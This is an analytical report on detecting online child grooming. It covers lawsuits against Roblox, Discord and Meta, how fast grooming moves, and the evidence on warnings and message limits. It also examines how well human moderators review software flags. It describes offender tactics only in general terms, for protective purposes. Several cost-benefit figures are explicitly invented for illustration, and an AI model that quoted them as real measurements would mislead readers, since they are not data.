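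### Lawsuits over children whom nobody protected

Rebecca Dallas sued Roblox and Discord in California in September 2025 after her 15-year-old son took his own life. According to her complaint, a man posing as a child had befriended the boy on Roblox, persuaded him to continue on Discord, and used threats to obtain sexual images. Dallas argues that both companies failed to check ages and to protect children from adults. These are allegations from one side, but the sequence they describe is what research on grooming would predict.

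Many other families have made similar claims. In December 2025 a US judicial panel combined dozens of federal lawsuits against Roblox in one California court, and several states have sued separately. Louisiana's complaint of August 2025 accuses the company of failing to provide basic safety controls and to warn parents. Roblox denies knowingly putting users at risk and points to its investment in safety. Most of the allegations concern the design of the service, such as unverified ages and open messaging. They rarely show whether Sentinel or an earlier detector examined a particular conversation, so these cases are not necessarily false negatives.

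New Jersey alleges in a lawsuit filed against Discord in April 2025 that a feature the company promoted as protection against explicit images did not, by default, scan messages between users who had accepted each other as friends. Discord disputes the state's claims. If the allegation is right, the protection stopped once a child accepted a stranger as a friend, which is the step a groomer works towards.

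Other court records concern problems that a company already knew about. In a brief made public in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta cite testimony by Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, that in 2020 an account could collect 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before the 17th led to a suspension. These violations were not necessarily grooming, and Meta says the plaintiffs quote selectively. But with a threshold of 17, even a perfect detector would rarely stop contact quickly.

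The same brief alleges that Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 making all teenagers' accounts private by default, to keep adult strangers from contacting them. According to the plaintiffs, the company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta introduced the setting for some younger teenagers in 2021 and for teenagers generally in 2024. The testimony in New Mexico about 8 million accounts that had interacted inappropriately with children also suggests that Meta had information it could have acted on earlier. Changing a classifier's threshold would not correct this kind of delay, because the decision lay with managers.

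Missing a case can lead to harm well beyond the chat. *Victims of Technology-Assisted Child Sexual Abuse*, a review of earlier research, found that in studies of online grooming, both online and offline assaults followed directly from online contact. *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity* describes digital technology as a way to extend abuse as well as start it. An offender who has obtained an image can keep using it against the child after losing the account on which they met.

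### How fast grooming moves

Grooming can be very quick. The linguist Nuria Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues studied chats between more than 250 groomers and adult volunteers of the Perverted Justice Foundation. News Sniffer's *Online grooming of children often 'alarmingly fast', researchers find* reports that their results contradict the idea that grooming is always slow. The Independent reported that the fastest offender mentioned sex after two minutes and that one arranged a meeting after 18 minutes.

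These are the extremes of a sample, and the offenders were talking to decoys, who often pushed for explicit messages and a meeting. Slower offenders may also have avoided the public chat rooms where the volunteers waited. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* describes grooming as a process that can last days, months or even years.

The claim that 98% of groomers reveal their intentions within two days has no identifiable source, and a company should not use it to set a deadline for its reviewers. It is also unclear what counts as revealing intentions, since an offender's first sexual remark may come weeks before a request for an image, or in the same minute.

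A review queue that takes a day could still interrupt an offender who spends months gaining a child's trust, but it would be far too slow for the man who arranged a meeting in 18 minutes. Moderators usually cannot tell from the first few messages which kind of case they have, so the share of cases that move faster than the queue is more useful for planning than the average duration of grooming. Nobody has published that share for a real service.

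### Why case reports cannot give error rates

In July 2025 Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. The 500 people who contacted the BBC equal 0.08% of that number, and the 36,000 signatures on a petition at the time equal 5.7%. Neither percentage is an error rate, because some of the complainants faced other accusations, some may have broken the rules, and many innocent users probably never wrote to a journalist or signed anything.

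Lawsuits undercount missed cases because they include only children whose abuse came to light and whose families could find a lawyer and were willing to sue. Successful interventions are also hard to see, because a child protected by a timely block has no reason to sue and may never learn what the block prevented.

Journalists also look for striking cases, so a nurse accused of child exploitation is more likely to appear in the news than an offender whom Instagram banned correctly. The reports prove that both kinds of mistake happen and show how some came about. To find out which is more common, a company would have to check random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations.

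### The case for acting before a person has looked

The best argument for letting software act before a human reviews the case is that a child can send an image in seconds, and no later decision can take it back. In 2022, Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, died by suicide less than six hours after offenders first contacted him on Instagram, according to US prosecutors. The offenders had used a hacked account to pose as a girl, and demanded money once they had a sexual image. A review the next morning would have come too late, although this was sextortion, with little of the slow trust-building of other grooming cases.

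A short hold on messages, by contrast, does an innocent pair little harm. Suppose a moderator will read a flagged conversation in six hours, and the software can stop the messages until then. The moderator's decision settles what happens afterwards, so only the six hours matter. Using invented values again, suppose the hold prevents 50 units of harm if the case is grooming and causes 2 if it is not. By the earlier rule, the company should impose the hold when the probability of grooming exceeds 2/52, or about 4%. The invented detector's precision would be too low when it searched all conversations (1.9%) but high enough when it searched only riskier ones (17%), even though it made more mistakes among them.

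That calculation assumes the hold ends when a moderator clears the users. Suppose a fault like Discord's turns one wrongful hold in 20 into a lasting ban that causes 300 units of harm. The average harm to an innocent person rises from 2 units to 16.9, and the hold is justified only if precision is above 25%. At 17% precision, the company should wait for the moderator's review before imposing a hold.

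Companies can keep quick action justifiable by limiting the harm it can do. They can prevent the software from banning accounts and make each hold expire unless a person renews it. But if moderators fall behind, an expired hold lets a real groomer contact the child again. Holds therefore have to last longer than the slowest review the company expects, and urgent cases have to reach a person well before the hold expires.

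## What studies of warnings and message limits show

A hold on messages stops two people from talking, so someone has to review it soon. Warnings and general limits on who may write to a child interfere much less, so a company could let software apply them with less review. But if a company only shows a warning, the child's safety depends on whether the warning works. Companies and researchers have measured what people tap, block and search for after a warning. They know much less about whether warnings end contact with a groomer or prevent abuse.

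### How the milder measures work

Instagram's safety notices remind teenagers in private chats to be careful and block and report anyone who makes them uncomfortable. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) describes several additions. A new chat shows safety tips, a block option and the month in which the other account joined Instagram. A location notice tells users that the other person may be in a different country, because sextortion scammers often lie about where they live. A new button blocks and reports an account in one step. If a child only blocks an adult, Meta may never review the account, and the adult can write to someone else.

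A message limit can be applied without assessing any conversation. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Meta was changing its default settings so that users under 16 in the United States, and under 18 in the UK and Europe, would receive messages only from people they were already connected to. The limit also covered messages from other teenagers, and teenagers with supervised accounts needed a parent's approval to change the setting.

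Software can briefly hold back a picture and show a prompt to check that the child wants to send it, which gives the child time to reconsider. Instagram does something similar when a user is about to forward a suspected nude image, and it blurs such images when they arrive.

Software can also send warnings to the suspected adult. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, an announcement of 16 November 2026, describes measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Newsroom America reports that someone who uses ChatGPT to look for abuse material receives a warning that explains the consequences and a 24-hour pause, during which specialist support remains available. A chat service could send a similar message to an adult whose conversation with a child looks like grooming.

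### What children do about sexual contact online

For *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), Thorn surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 online between 12 November and 1 December 2025. Of these, 27% said they had at some point had an online sexual interaction on a platform, meaning that someone had sent them sexual messages or nude images, asked them for a nude image, or asked them to join a sexually explicit video stream. The figure was 34% for teenagers and 16% for children aged 9 to 12.

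Of those who had such an interaction, 75% blocked the person and 53% reported them to the platform. Only 46% told a friend, a parent or another trusted adult, and 20% turned to no one for support. Of this small group, 45% said they felt embarrassed and worried about being judged. One 14-year-old boy thought reporting people made you a snitch. A 17-year-old girl preferred blocking because a report sometimes leads to nothing.

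These figures suggest that many children will use a block button if they have one. But Thorn recruited the children from opt-in panels and needed a parent's consent, so children in unsupportive or very restrictive homes may have been less likely to take part. The survey also asked about openly sexual contact, whereas grooming often begins with friendly conversation.

Adelaide University reports that grooming-related messages had reached almost two-thirds of the children in a South Australian survey in late 2024, compared with roughly 5% to 30% in earlier studies. The researchers used a broader definition, which covered more kinds of behaviour and any stranger online, not just people the children believed were adults. Some of the messages may therefore have been harmless. For example, either a groomer or another child could ask the question in the title of InDaily's *‘Do your parents check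 your phone?’* (2026).

One of the researchers, Dr Logos, told InDaily that the study could not determine whether children felt neutral about such messages because they had failed to recognise grooming. A child who doesn't recognise grooming has no reason to block anyone. A notice could help such a child most, but Thorn's figures don't show how the child would respond.

### What Instagram's figures measure

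According to Meta, safety notices led to 1 million blocks and 1 million reports by teenagers in June 2025. Meta does not say how many notices it showed or how many of those accounts teenagers would have blocked anyway. It could measure the effect by leaving the notice out of a random sample of chats and comparing the results. The total also does not separate blocks of groomers from blocks of spammers or classmates.

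Teenagers and young adults saw the location notice 1 million times that month, and one in ten tapped it to learn more. A tap shows that someone noticed the message, but not whether they stopped replying. Others may have stopped without tapping.

Meta's figure for forwarded images is more informative. In May 2025, people who saw a warning before forwarding a suspected nude image decided against it about 45% of the time. Many of them would probably have forwarded it without the warning, since they had already started to. This suggests a short pause can change behaviour, although Meta gives no comparison group. Forwarding someone else's picture also differs from sending one's own to a groomer who keeps asking for it.

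Even blocking someone may not end the contact. In a 2020 Thorn survey, more than half of the children who had blocked someone said the same person had contacted them again, through a new account or on another platform.

Meta also limits what adults can see if teenagers have blocked them. It treats these adults as potentially suspicious, avoids recommending them accounts that mainly feature children, and makes those accounts harder for them to find. If a teenager blocks an uncle for being annoying, the uncle may never notice these limits, and nobody has accused him of anything. Software can make this kind of decision without a person reviewing each case.

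### Whether message limits keep groomers out

The South Australian researchers found that children who used privacy settings were just as likely to receive grooming-related messages as children who didn't. Logos told InDaily that these settings are important but may "only be effective to a point".

This is a reason not to rely on message limits alone, but it does not prove that they fail. Privacy settings can include many things besides a ban on messages from strangers. Some children may also have turned them on after a stranger bothered them, which would hide any benefit. Meta's 2024 rules allow a better comparison, because 16- and 17-year-olds had the stricter limit in Britain but not in the United States. Meta could compare how reports of grooming changed in the two groups after the limit took effect.

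Limits on messages from strangers don't block every adult who grooms children. In Finkelhor and colleagues' survey, about 80% of the young people groomed online by an adult knew the adult offline, so the adult may already have been among their contacts. A stranger can also get past the limit once the child accepts a connection request.

False ages weaken the limits further. In Thorn's survey, 47% of minors had used a service before they were old enough, and 63% of those, or about 30% of all minors surveyed, had lied about their age or birthday to get in. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13, the company's records will list the child as 18 at age 15, and the protection will end three years early. Thorn suggests that safety teams check which protections disappear when a 12-year-old enters an adult's date of birth.

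A limit on one service may also move the contact elsewhere. *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), from the British children's charity NSPCC, warns that offenders can take conversations from games and social networks to private or encrypted channels.

A general message limit applies to everyone, and a blocked message doesn't mean its sender is suspected of anything, so nobody needs to review each one. The drawback is that teenagers miss some messages they would have welcomed, such as one from a new teammate. Even with a general limit in place, someone still needs to review a particular conversation once a detector has flagged it.

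### Warnings to people who seek illegal images

The strongest evidence that warnings change behaviour comes from experiments with adult men. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) set up a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to enter, they were randomly assigned to see no warning, a message that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, or the same message with an animation. Without a warning, 60% went on to attempt access, compared with 43% of those who saw the message alone and 38% of those who also saw the animation. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between 60% and 43% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 43% and 38% could easily be.

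CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates crime prevention programmes, rates warnings to people who seek abuse material as effective, based on more than one study. Researchers often have to use a substitute for that material. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), for example, tested both kinds of message on 474 men aged 18 to 30 who tried to enter a decoy site for "barely legal" pornography. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* came closer to real offending with a 140-day experiment in 2025 on Ahmia.fi, a dark web search engine.

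The results of a British project look very different depending on which outcome is measured. From 2021, people who searched Pornhub for terms associated with abuse material saw a warning, and from March 2022 they also saw a chatbot. Both pointed to an anonymous helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) report in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the chatbot appeared between 2.2 and 2.8 million times, depending on whose count is used. It led to 490 visits to the helpline's website, or about one for every 5,000 appearances, and at least 68 calls or chats from 46 people.

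The project drew very few clicks, but searches for abuse material fell significantly while it ran. NWG Network reports that one warning was enough to stop people in 82% of sessions. However, the evaluation had no control group and no data from before the first warning. Some people might have searched only once even without a warning, and others may have gone to another site.

A groomer may react differently from someone searching for images. He may have spent weeks gaining a child's trust, and a warning could prompt him to move the conversation to another app. A message offering help might still deter an adult who has only begun to behave inappropriately. But it would hurt an innocent adult more than a general safety notice would bother a child. Suppose the message causes 5 units of harm if the adult is innocent and prevents 99 if the suspicion is right. By the earlier rule, the company should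 send it only if the probability of grooming exceeds about 5%, compared with 1% for the warning to the child.

Takano (2025) describes a test closer to grooming, on Pigg Party, a service where players chat through avatars. In the test, messages went to users at risk of breaking the rules on sexual conduct and to users at risk of being targeted by such violations. Takano points out that a child whom a predator has manipulated into sending a sexual photo is both violator and victim. Sending a threatening message to everyone who breaks the rules could therefore frighten a child who needs protection.

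### Clicks, contact and abuse

The evidence looks quite different depending on which outcome one considers.

| Measure | Reaction to the message | Whether contact or searching stopped | Whether it prevented abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram safety notice | 1 million blocks and 1 million reports in a month | Blocks stop contact between two accounts, but the person may return | No figures |
| Instagram location notice | One in ten users tapped it | No figures | No figures |
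| Privacy settings in South Australia | Does not apply | Children received grooming-related messages equally often with and without them | No figures |
| Warning and chatbot on Pornhub | 490 visits to the helpline's website | Searches fell, but there was no earlier baseline | No figures |
| Warning before a fake website | Does not apply | 43% or 38% tried to enter, compared with 60% without a warning | No figures |

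The fake website provides the only randomised comparison in the table, and it involved neither children nor grooming.

The missing figures affect whether even a warning is worth sending. In the earlier example, a warning caused 1 unit of harm to an innocent pair and prevented 99 units in a real case. With 980 true flags and 49,995 false ones, warnings do more good than harm only if each warning in a real case prevents more than about 51 units on average. If warnings work only half as well as assumed, the company should not send them at that precision.

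### Whether a groomed child will listen

A child who trusts an adult may ignore a warning about that adult or show it to them, as an article on alerts in PoliticsHome acknowledges. If an alert leaves a child with doubts, the person who triggered it will answer them, or the child will ignore the alert. The article therefore recommends giving children enough information to decide what to do, along with links to people who can help. It also says that alerts do not replace a company's legal duty to report.

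Facts about the other account may persuade a child more than general advice. In Thorn's survey, 70% of minors said they would be more likely to report someone who made them uncomfortable if they believed the person was lying about who they were. A notice that a supposed local teenager seems to be writing from another country gives the child a reason to believe the person is lying. But the minors surveyed were predicting their own behavior, and a child who has grown attached to the person may act differently.

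Fear of the adult's reaction also affects whether children report. 79% of respondents said anonymity would make them more likely to report, but only 29% said the same if the other person would know who had reported them. A notice should therefore make clear that the adult will not learn about a report. It should also avoid revealing that software has flagged the conversation, in case the child shows the notice to the adult. But vaguer wording is easier for the adult to explain away.

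Of the children surveyed, 71% said they would be more likely to report if a real person at the company evaluated the report, compared with 39% if an AI program did. A company that automates its warnings and dismisses its human reviewers may receive fewer reports.

Children can help design warnings. SPRITE+'s *Towards AI Supported Moderation to Promote Child Safety Online* describes a British project that will ask children what makes an interaction feel unsafe, and when they would welcome a prompt to pause and think rather than feel controlled or judged. The project has not reported results yet. In Thorn's survey, 36% of minors wanted pop-up messages that check how safe they feel, and 53% wanted information on how to report people.

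A groomed child may still ignore the warning. The safest arrangement is for the software to show the warning and send the case to a moderator at the same time, so that the child's protection does not depend on the child's response.

### How quickly warnings lose their effect

If most warnings are false, children may learn to dismiss them all. The invented detector produces 51 false flags for every true one overall, but a groomed child would see far fewer false warnings, because most go to children whom nobody is grooming. If a groomed child has 1,000 conversations, one of them with a groomer, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the child sees about five false warnings and probably one true one.

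An average of five false warnings per child over several years may be tolerable, but errors tend to repeat. If they all fall on a tenth of the children, those children see about 50 each. A swimmer who gets a warning whenever the coach arranges a lift will soon stop reading the warnings. The company could show only one warning per contact unless something new happens, and let the child mark the coach as someone they know. That mark should stop the repeated warnings, but the software should keep checking for grooming, because most groomers in Finkelhor and colleagues' survey were people the child knew.

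The Pornhub project offers some indirect evidence on fatigue. Scanlan and colleagues found that fewer users asked the chatbot about the helpline over time. Users may have grown tired of the message, but there were also fewer searches to trigger it, and the people most open to help may have responded early.

The form of a warning may matter as well. If the child has to tap a button before the chat continues, the warning is harder to overlook but more annoying when it is wrong. A company could use a notice that doesn't interrupt the chat for weak flags, and require a tap only for strong flags or when a child is about to send an image.

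### How a company could test a warning on children

A company could test two notices without leaving any child unprotected. It would assign them at random to flagged conversations, send every case to a moderator as usual, and record whether the child ended the contact before the moderator acted. If 20% of groomed children ended contact with the current notice and 30% with a new one, the company would need about 290 confirmed grooming cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yubo's moderators confirmed 3,742 solicitation cases in the EU in 2024, so a service with that many cases could finish the trial within a few months.

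The trial would measure whether contact ended on that service. To find out whether ending contact there prevented abuse, researchers would also have to follow up with the children months later, because the adult may have reached them through another app.

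## What studies of human reviewers show

Companies usually leave decisions about permanent bans and police reports to human moderators. To protect both innocent users and children, moderators must catch the software's false flags without dismissing its correct ones. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from studies of students, radiologists, fingerprint examiners and child-welfare workers rather than moderators.

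### How well people recognise grooming

Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave 526 American undergraduates one of three versions of a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In the first, John behaved as groomers often do, such as always offering to drive Robbie home. In the second, he kept a proper distance. The third was the grooming story with the added information that a court had convicted John of molesting 20 children. Students who read either of the first two versions estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely John was to be a child molester. Those who read the third estimated what they would have said without knowing about the conviction.

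John's average rating was 17 from students who read the harmless story, 31 from those who read the grooming story and 61 from those who knew about the conviction. The grooming story raised some suspicion, but it was weak, and the ratings overlapped a great deal. Assuming the ratings follow bell curves, a rough estimate is that a random reader of the grooming story would rate John higher than a random reader of the harmless one only about 63% of the time.

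The gap between 31 and 61 is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse* (2022) also found that people rated abuse as more likely after learning it had happened.

A second experiment by the same researchers, *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), was less encouraging. Readers gave similar ratings to six stories about different stages of grooming, which suggests that people may not recognise grooming in advance. Both experiments used short stories. The first described offline contact and tested students at a college that specialises in criminal justice. Moderators have more training, but they also have to guess people's ages. Police Professional's *Software developers tackle online child ‘grooming’* describes an older test at Lancaster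 University in which even 17-year-olds struggled to tell whether they were chatting with a child or an adult posing as one.

Hindsight bias also affects how a company investigates its mistakes. Staff who know that a man went on to abuse a child will probably find the early messages damning and blame the moderator who cleared him. It would be fairer to mix that conversation with harmless ones and have moderators who don't know the outcome review them all. If most of these moderators also clear it, the company has a problem with its procedure or training rather than with one employee.

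### How far experts agree

Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation*, looked for eleven strategies, such as building rapport and testing boundaries, in chats between offenders and the Perverted Justice decoys. Labelling 6,771 messages from 24 chats took experts more than 600 hours, or over five minutes a message. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

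kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare strategies. One of them, making sex seem normal or playing down the age difference, appeared in 3% of the messages. If two people each gave that label to a random 3% of messages, they would agree on 94% of all messages, but their kappa would be 0.

For four of the strategies, including that one, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.91 between two sets of human labels and 0.58 between people and the software. However, one of the researchers produced the second human set by checking existing labels, which probably raised agreement between the human sets, so two moderators who read a chat separately might agree less.

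In another test, the software picked out passages from 67 conversations and an expert accepted or rejected them. Precision was about 94%. Recall was only 52% when the expert saw one passage for each strategy, and 63% when the expert saw three. The expert could remove most of the software's false positives but could not find a strategy in passages the software never selected. All the chats came from offenders, so the test doesn't measure how often an expert would wrongly confirm a flag on an innocent adult.

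### Deference to automated advice

People tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when a moderator suspends the cousin mainly because his messages scored 0.93. In errors of omission, they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

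Experiments show that people working with language models can miss many of the models' errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, fewer than the model alone. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5% right. This second group accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers, but when the model was wrong, they answered correctly only 47.5% of the time.

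*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This is a concern for companies that send moderators only the cases on which their software has low confidence, because its advice is least reliable there.

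People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Reviewers with AI advice checked whether lawsuits met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has failed to respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

The difference may partly depend on how easily people can check the advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. A moderator can quickly check whether a man asked a girl to keep their chats secret, but not whether he asked because he was planning a surprise party.

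Language models can now write explanations for moderators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes using models to deal with easy cases quickly and to give human experts reasons in hard ones. Models can also point to the relevant policy clauses or check a moderator's written decision for misunderstandings.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, though less so when the explanations were inconsistent. A fluent explanation of why a chat looks like grooming could therefore mislead moderators in the unclear cases they are supposed to judge. Linking to the messages may not solve this, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence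 behind an AI's answer.

Moderators would do better to read the conversation and record a first judgement before they see the software's score or explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance on the software. Moderators should still see the explanation afterwards, because the software may have detected something in a long chat that they missed.

### When real cases are rare, or nearly every flag is right

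People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In image-search experiments, rarity alone has raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The paper pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people more reluctant to say that a target was there, but did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other items. Experience does little to prevent the effect, which also appeared among trained radiologists and airport security officers in studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

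A similar shift would change the results of the invented service, where only 1 flag in 52 is true. The earlier calculation assumed that moderators confirm 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones. Suppose that, because true flags are rare, moderators confirm only 70% of them, but remain equally good at telling true flags from false ones. Under the standard model of such decisions, which represents the evidence in each group as a bell curve of the same width, they would then confirm 0.8% of false flags. That reduces the number of innocent cases they confirm from 2,500 to about 410 and raises precision from 26% to 63%. But they also dismiss 294 real cases instead of 98, which a company that tracked only precision would miss.

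The size of the effect in chat moderation is uncertain. The experiments used images, and small studies reported larger effects than big ones, possibly because journals published the most striking results. The shift is stronger when people learn after every decision whether they were right. Without such feedback, people in some sorting tasks do the opposite and widen their idea of what counts as a target as real ones become scarce. Companies seldom hear what became of their reports, so moderators might gradually start to treat awkward but harmless messages as grooming. A company would need to recheck samples of both confirmed and dismissed flags to find out which way its moderators are drifting.

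When most flags are correct, moderators may confirm them by habit. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, participants wrongly matched 45% of non-matching prints when matches and non-matches were equally common, and 70% when most pairs matched. Forensic science trainees did not do significantly better than novices. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, people also made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer.

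Yubo's moderators acted on about 87% of grooming flags in 2024, so a colleague who confirmed every flag without reading it would have matched their decisions about 87% of the time. High agreement with the software is therefore poor evidence that a moderator reads carefully.

Airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, where the T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials in which the T was more common and the students received feedback, the students also found more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments showed that the added targets had to resemble the real ones for this to work. However, *Comparing Breast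 Screening Protocols* found that test cases did not improve detection over double screening, which uses a second reader.

A company that tried this with grooming would need varied test cases, including grooming that develops slowly and without sexual language. Otherwise moderators might get better only at spotting obvious cases. If most flags in a queue are correct, the company should instead add harmless conversations and count how many its moderators wrongly confirm as grooming.

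### The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

The closest field study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Because of a technical fault, the software showed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to check whether workers followed the wrong scores.

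Call workers investigated 66% of all cases that the software had marked as mandatory to investigate, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers seem to have noticed real risks.

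The workers clearly used their own judgment, but the results are less reassuring about false positives. Workers investigated most of the cases that the software had mistakenly labelled mandatory, and outside the highest scores they showed no such clear pattern of correcting scores that were too high. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software should have calculated, whether or not it matched the child's actual situation.

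The call workers also had advantages that many moderators lack. They knew what the caller had said, they could open county records that still contained the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. A moderator who sees only the flagged messages has little independent information that could show the software is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not show which of these advantages mattered most, and they had to leave out calls about sexual abuse because the county must investigate all of them.

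### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

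Green argues that human reviewers cannot provide the protection these policies promise. They follow bad advice from software, override good advice, and often do no better even with an explanation. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. A right to have a person review a decision afterwards also helps little, because the people affected have already been harmed by then and must know how to ask for a review.

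Green's second argument is that policies requiring human review make faulty tools look safe and shift the blame for their mistakes onto the people using them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. A platform could shift blame in the same way if it gave moderators 50 false flags for every true one, advertised that people check them all, and disciplined a moderator who banned an innocent user. Green says that if a tool needs frequent correction, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

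The Allegheny study is evidence against the first argument. Green acknowledges it but contrasts it with research in which software errors made experts' judgements worse. In the more recent court study, reviewers also caught most of the AI's mistakes. Green considers it an open question how much human oversight could improve.

His second argument applies more to some uses of grooming detectors than to others. In the earlier arithmetic, moderators reached 26% precision, at which bans would be indefensible even if a moderator approved each one. If a flag leads only to a closer look, the same detector may be worth keeping, because the company would otherwise depend on user reports.

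### Reviewers' working conditions

According to Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, the company has specialist teams for child sexual exploitation, gives them additional training, periodically checks decisions and offers reviewers counselling. Its *Content review* explains that reviewers consider messages and context, and can question the person who reported the content or consult in-house experts. Microsoft gives no figures there for how long a review takes or how many mistakes the checks find.

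Lack of time can limit how well moderators review grooming cases. The grooming chats in the SCoRL test averaged 2,050 turns. If each turn has seven words and a moderator reads 240 words a minute, one chat takes about an hour. In the five minutes assumed earlier, the moderator could read about 170 turns. That may be enough to clear a grandfather who wants beach photos, but not to judge months of contact. *Power Echoes* also cites evidence that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement.

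Shortcuts can make this worse. In *The importance of human content moderators*, INHOPE, an international association of internet hotlines, recommends keyword searches for sexual requests within the first two days of contact. It bases this advice on the 98% claim discussed earlier, which it credits to the University of Gothenburg without naming a study. A moderator who relied on this search alone would miss a groomer who waited longer or wrote indirectly.

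Review work can also harm the reviewers. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, warned of lasting psychological damage and tested whether people could classify images blurred to show no more than necessary. Blurring can spare a moderator the pictures in a grooming case, but somebody still has to read the messages. Specialist queues concentrate that reading on a few people. Regular breaks from the queue would reduce their exposure, but the company would then need more trained specialists than the number of cases alone would require.

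### What a meaningful review needs

These findings suggest six conditions for a review that can correct the software.

| What the reviewer needs | Reason | How a company could check |
|---|---|---|
| The whole relevant conversation | A few flagged lines rarely reveal the relationship or the sequence of events | Compare decisions on excerpts with decisions on full chats |
| The reasons for the flag, after a first reading | They help in long chats but encourage deference if they come first | Add cases with wrong explanations and count how often reviewers accept them |
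| Authority to clear the flag | Reviewers correct little if agreeing with the software is always easier | Compare reviewers' decisions with what happened to the accounts |
| Enough time | Tired or hurried people judge less well | Have someone recheck a sample without a time limit |
| Independence from the first decision | A second reader may simply repeat the first one's mistake | Hide the first decision in a sample of cases |
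| Child-protection expertise | Flattery and the building of trust are harder to recognise than physical or sexual behaviour | Test reviewers on known cases and similar harmless ones |

Reviewers need to be able to overrule the software in practice, as well as having formal authority to do so. In Allegheny County, a worker could accept a mandatory label without approval but needed a supervisor's approval to reject it, so following the software was easier than overruling it. At Discord, reviewers cleared users, but a software fault kept the bans in place.

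The value of a second moderator depends heavily on whether they judge cases independently of the first. In the earlier example, adding a second moderator raised precision from 26% to 86% if the two made their mistakes independently. If the second instead repeats the first one's decision in half of the cases and judges the rest independently, precision reaches only 39%. Hiding the first decision from the second moderator takes almost no effort and could prevent much of that loss.

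### Review first, or pause and then review

In the earlier calculation, a six-hour pause before review was justified only when the service narrowed its search to riskier conversations. In that search, the software flags 980 real cases and 4,950 innocent ones, a precision of 17%. Pausing all of them prevents 49,000 units of harm and causes 9,900. The pause protects children while they wait for review, but it doesn't make the moderators' decisions more accurate. With or without the pause, moderators dismiss 98 real cases and confirm about 250 innocent ones.

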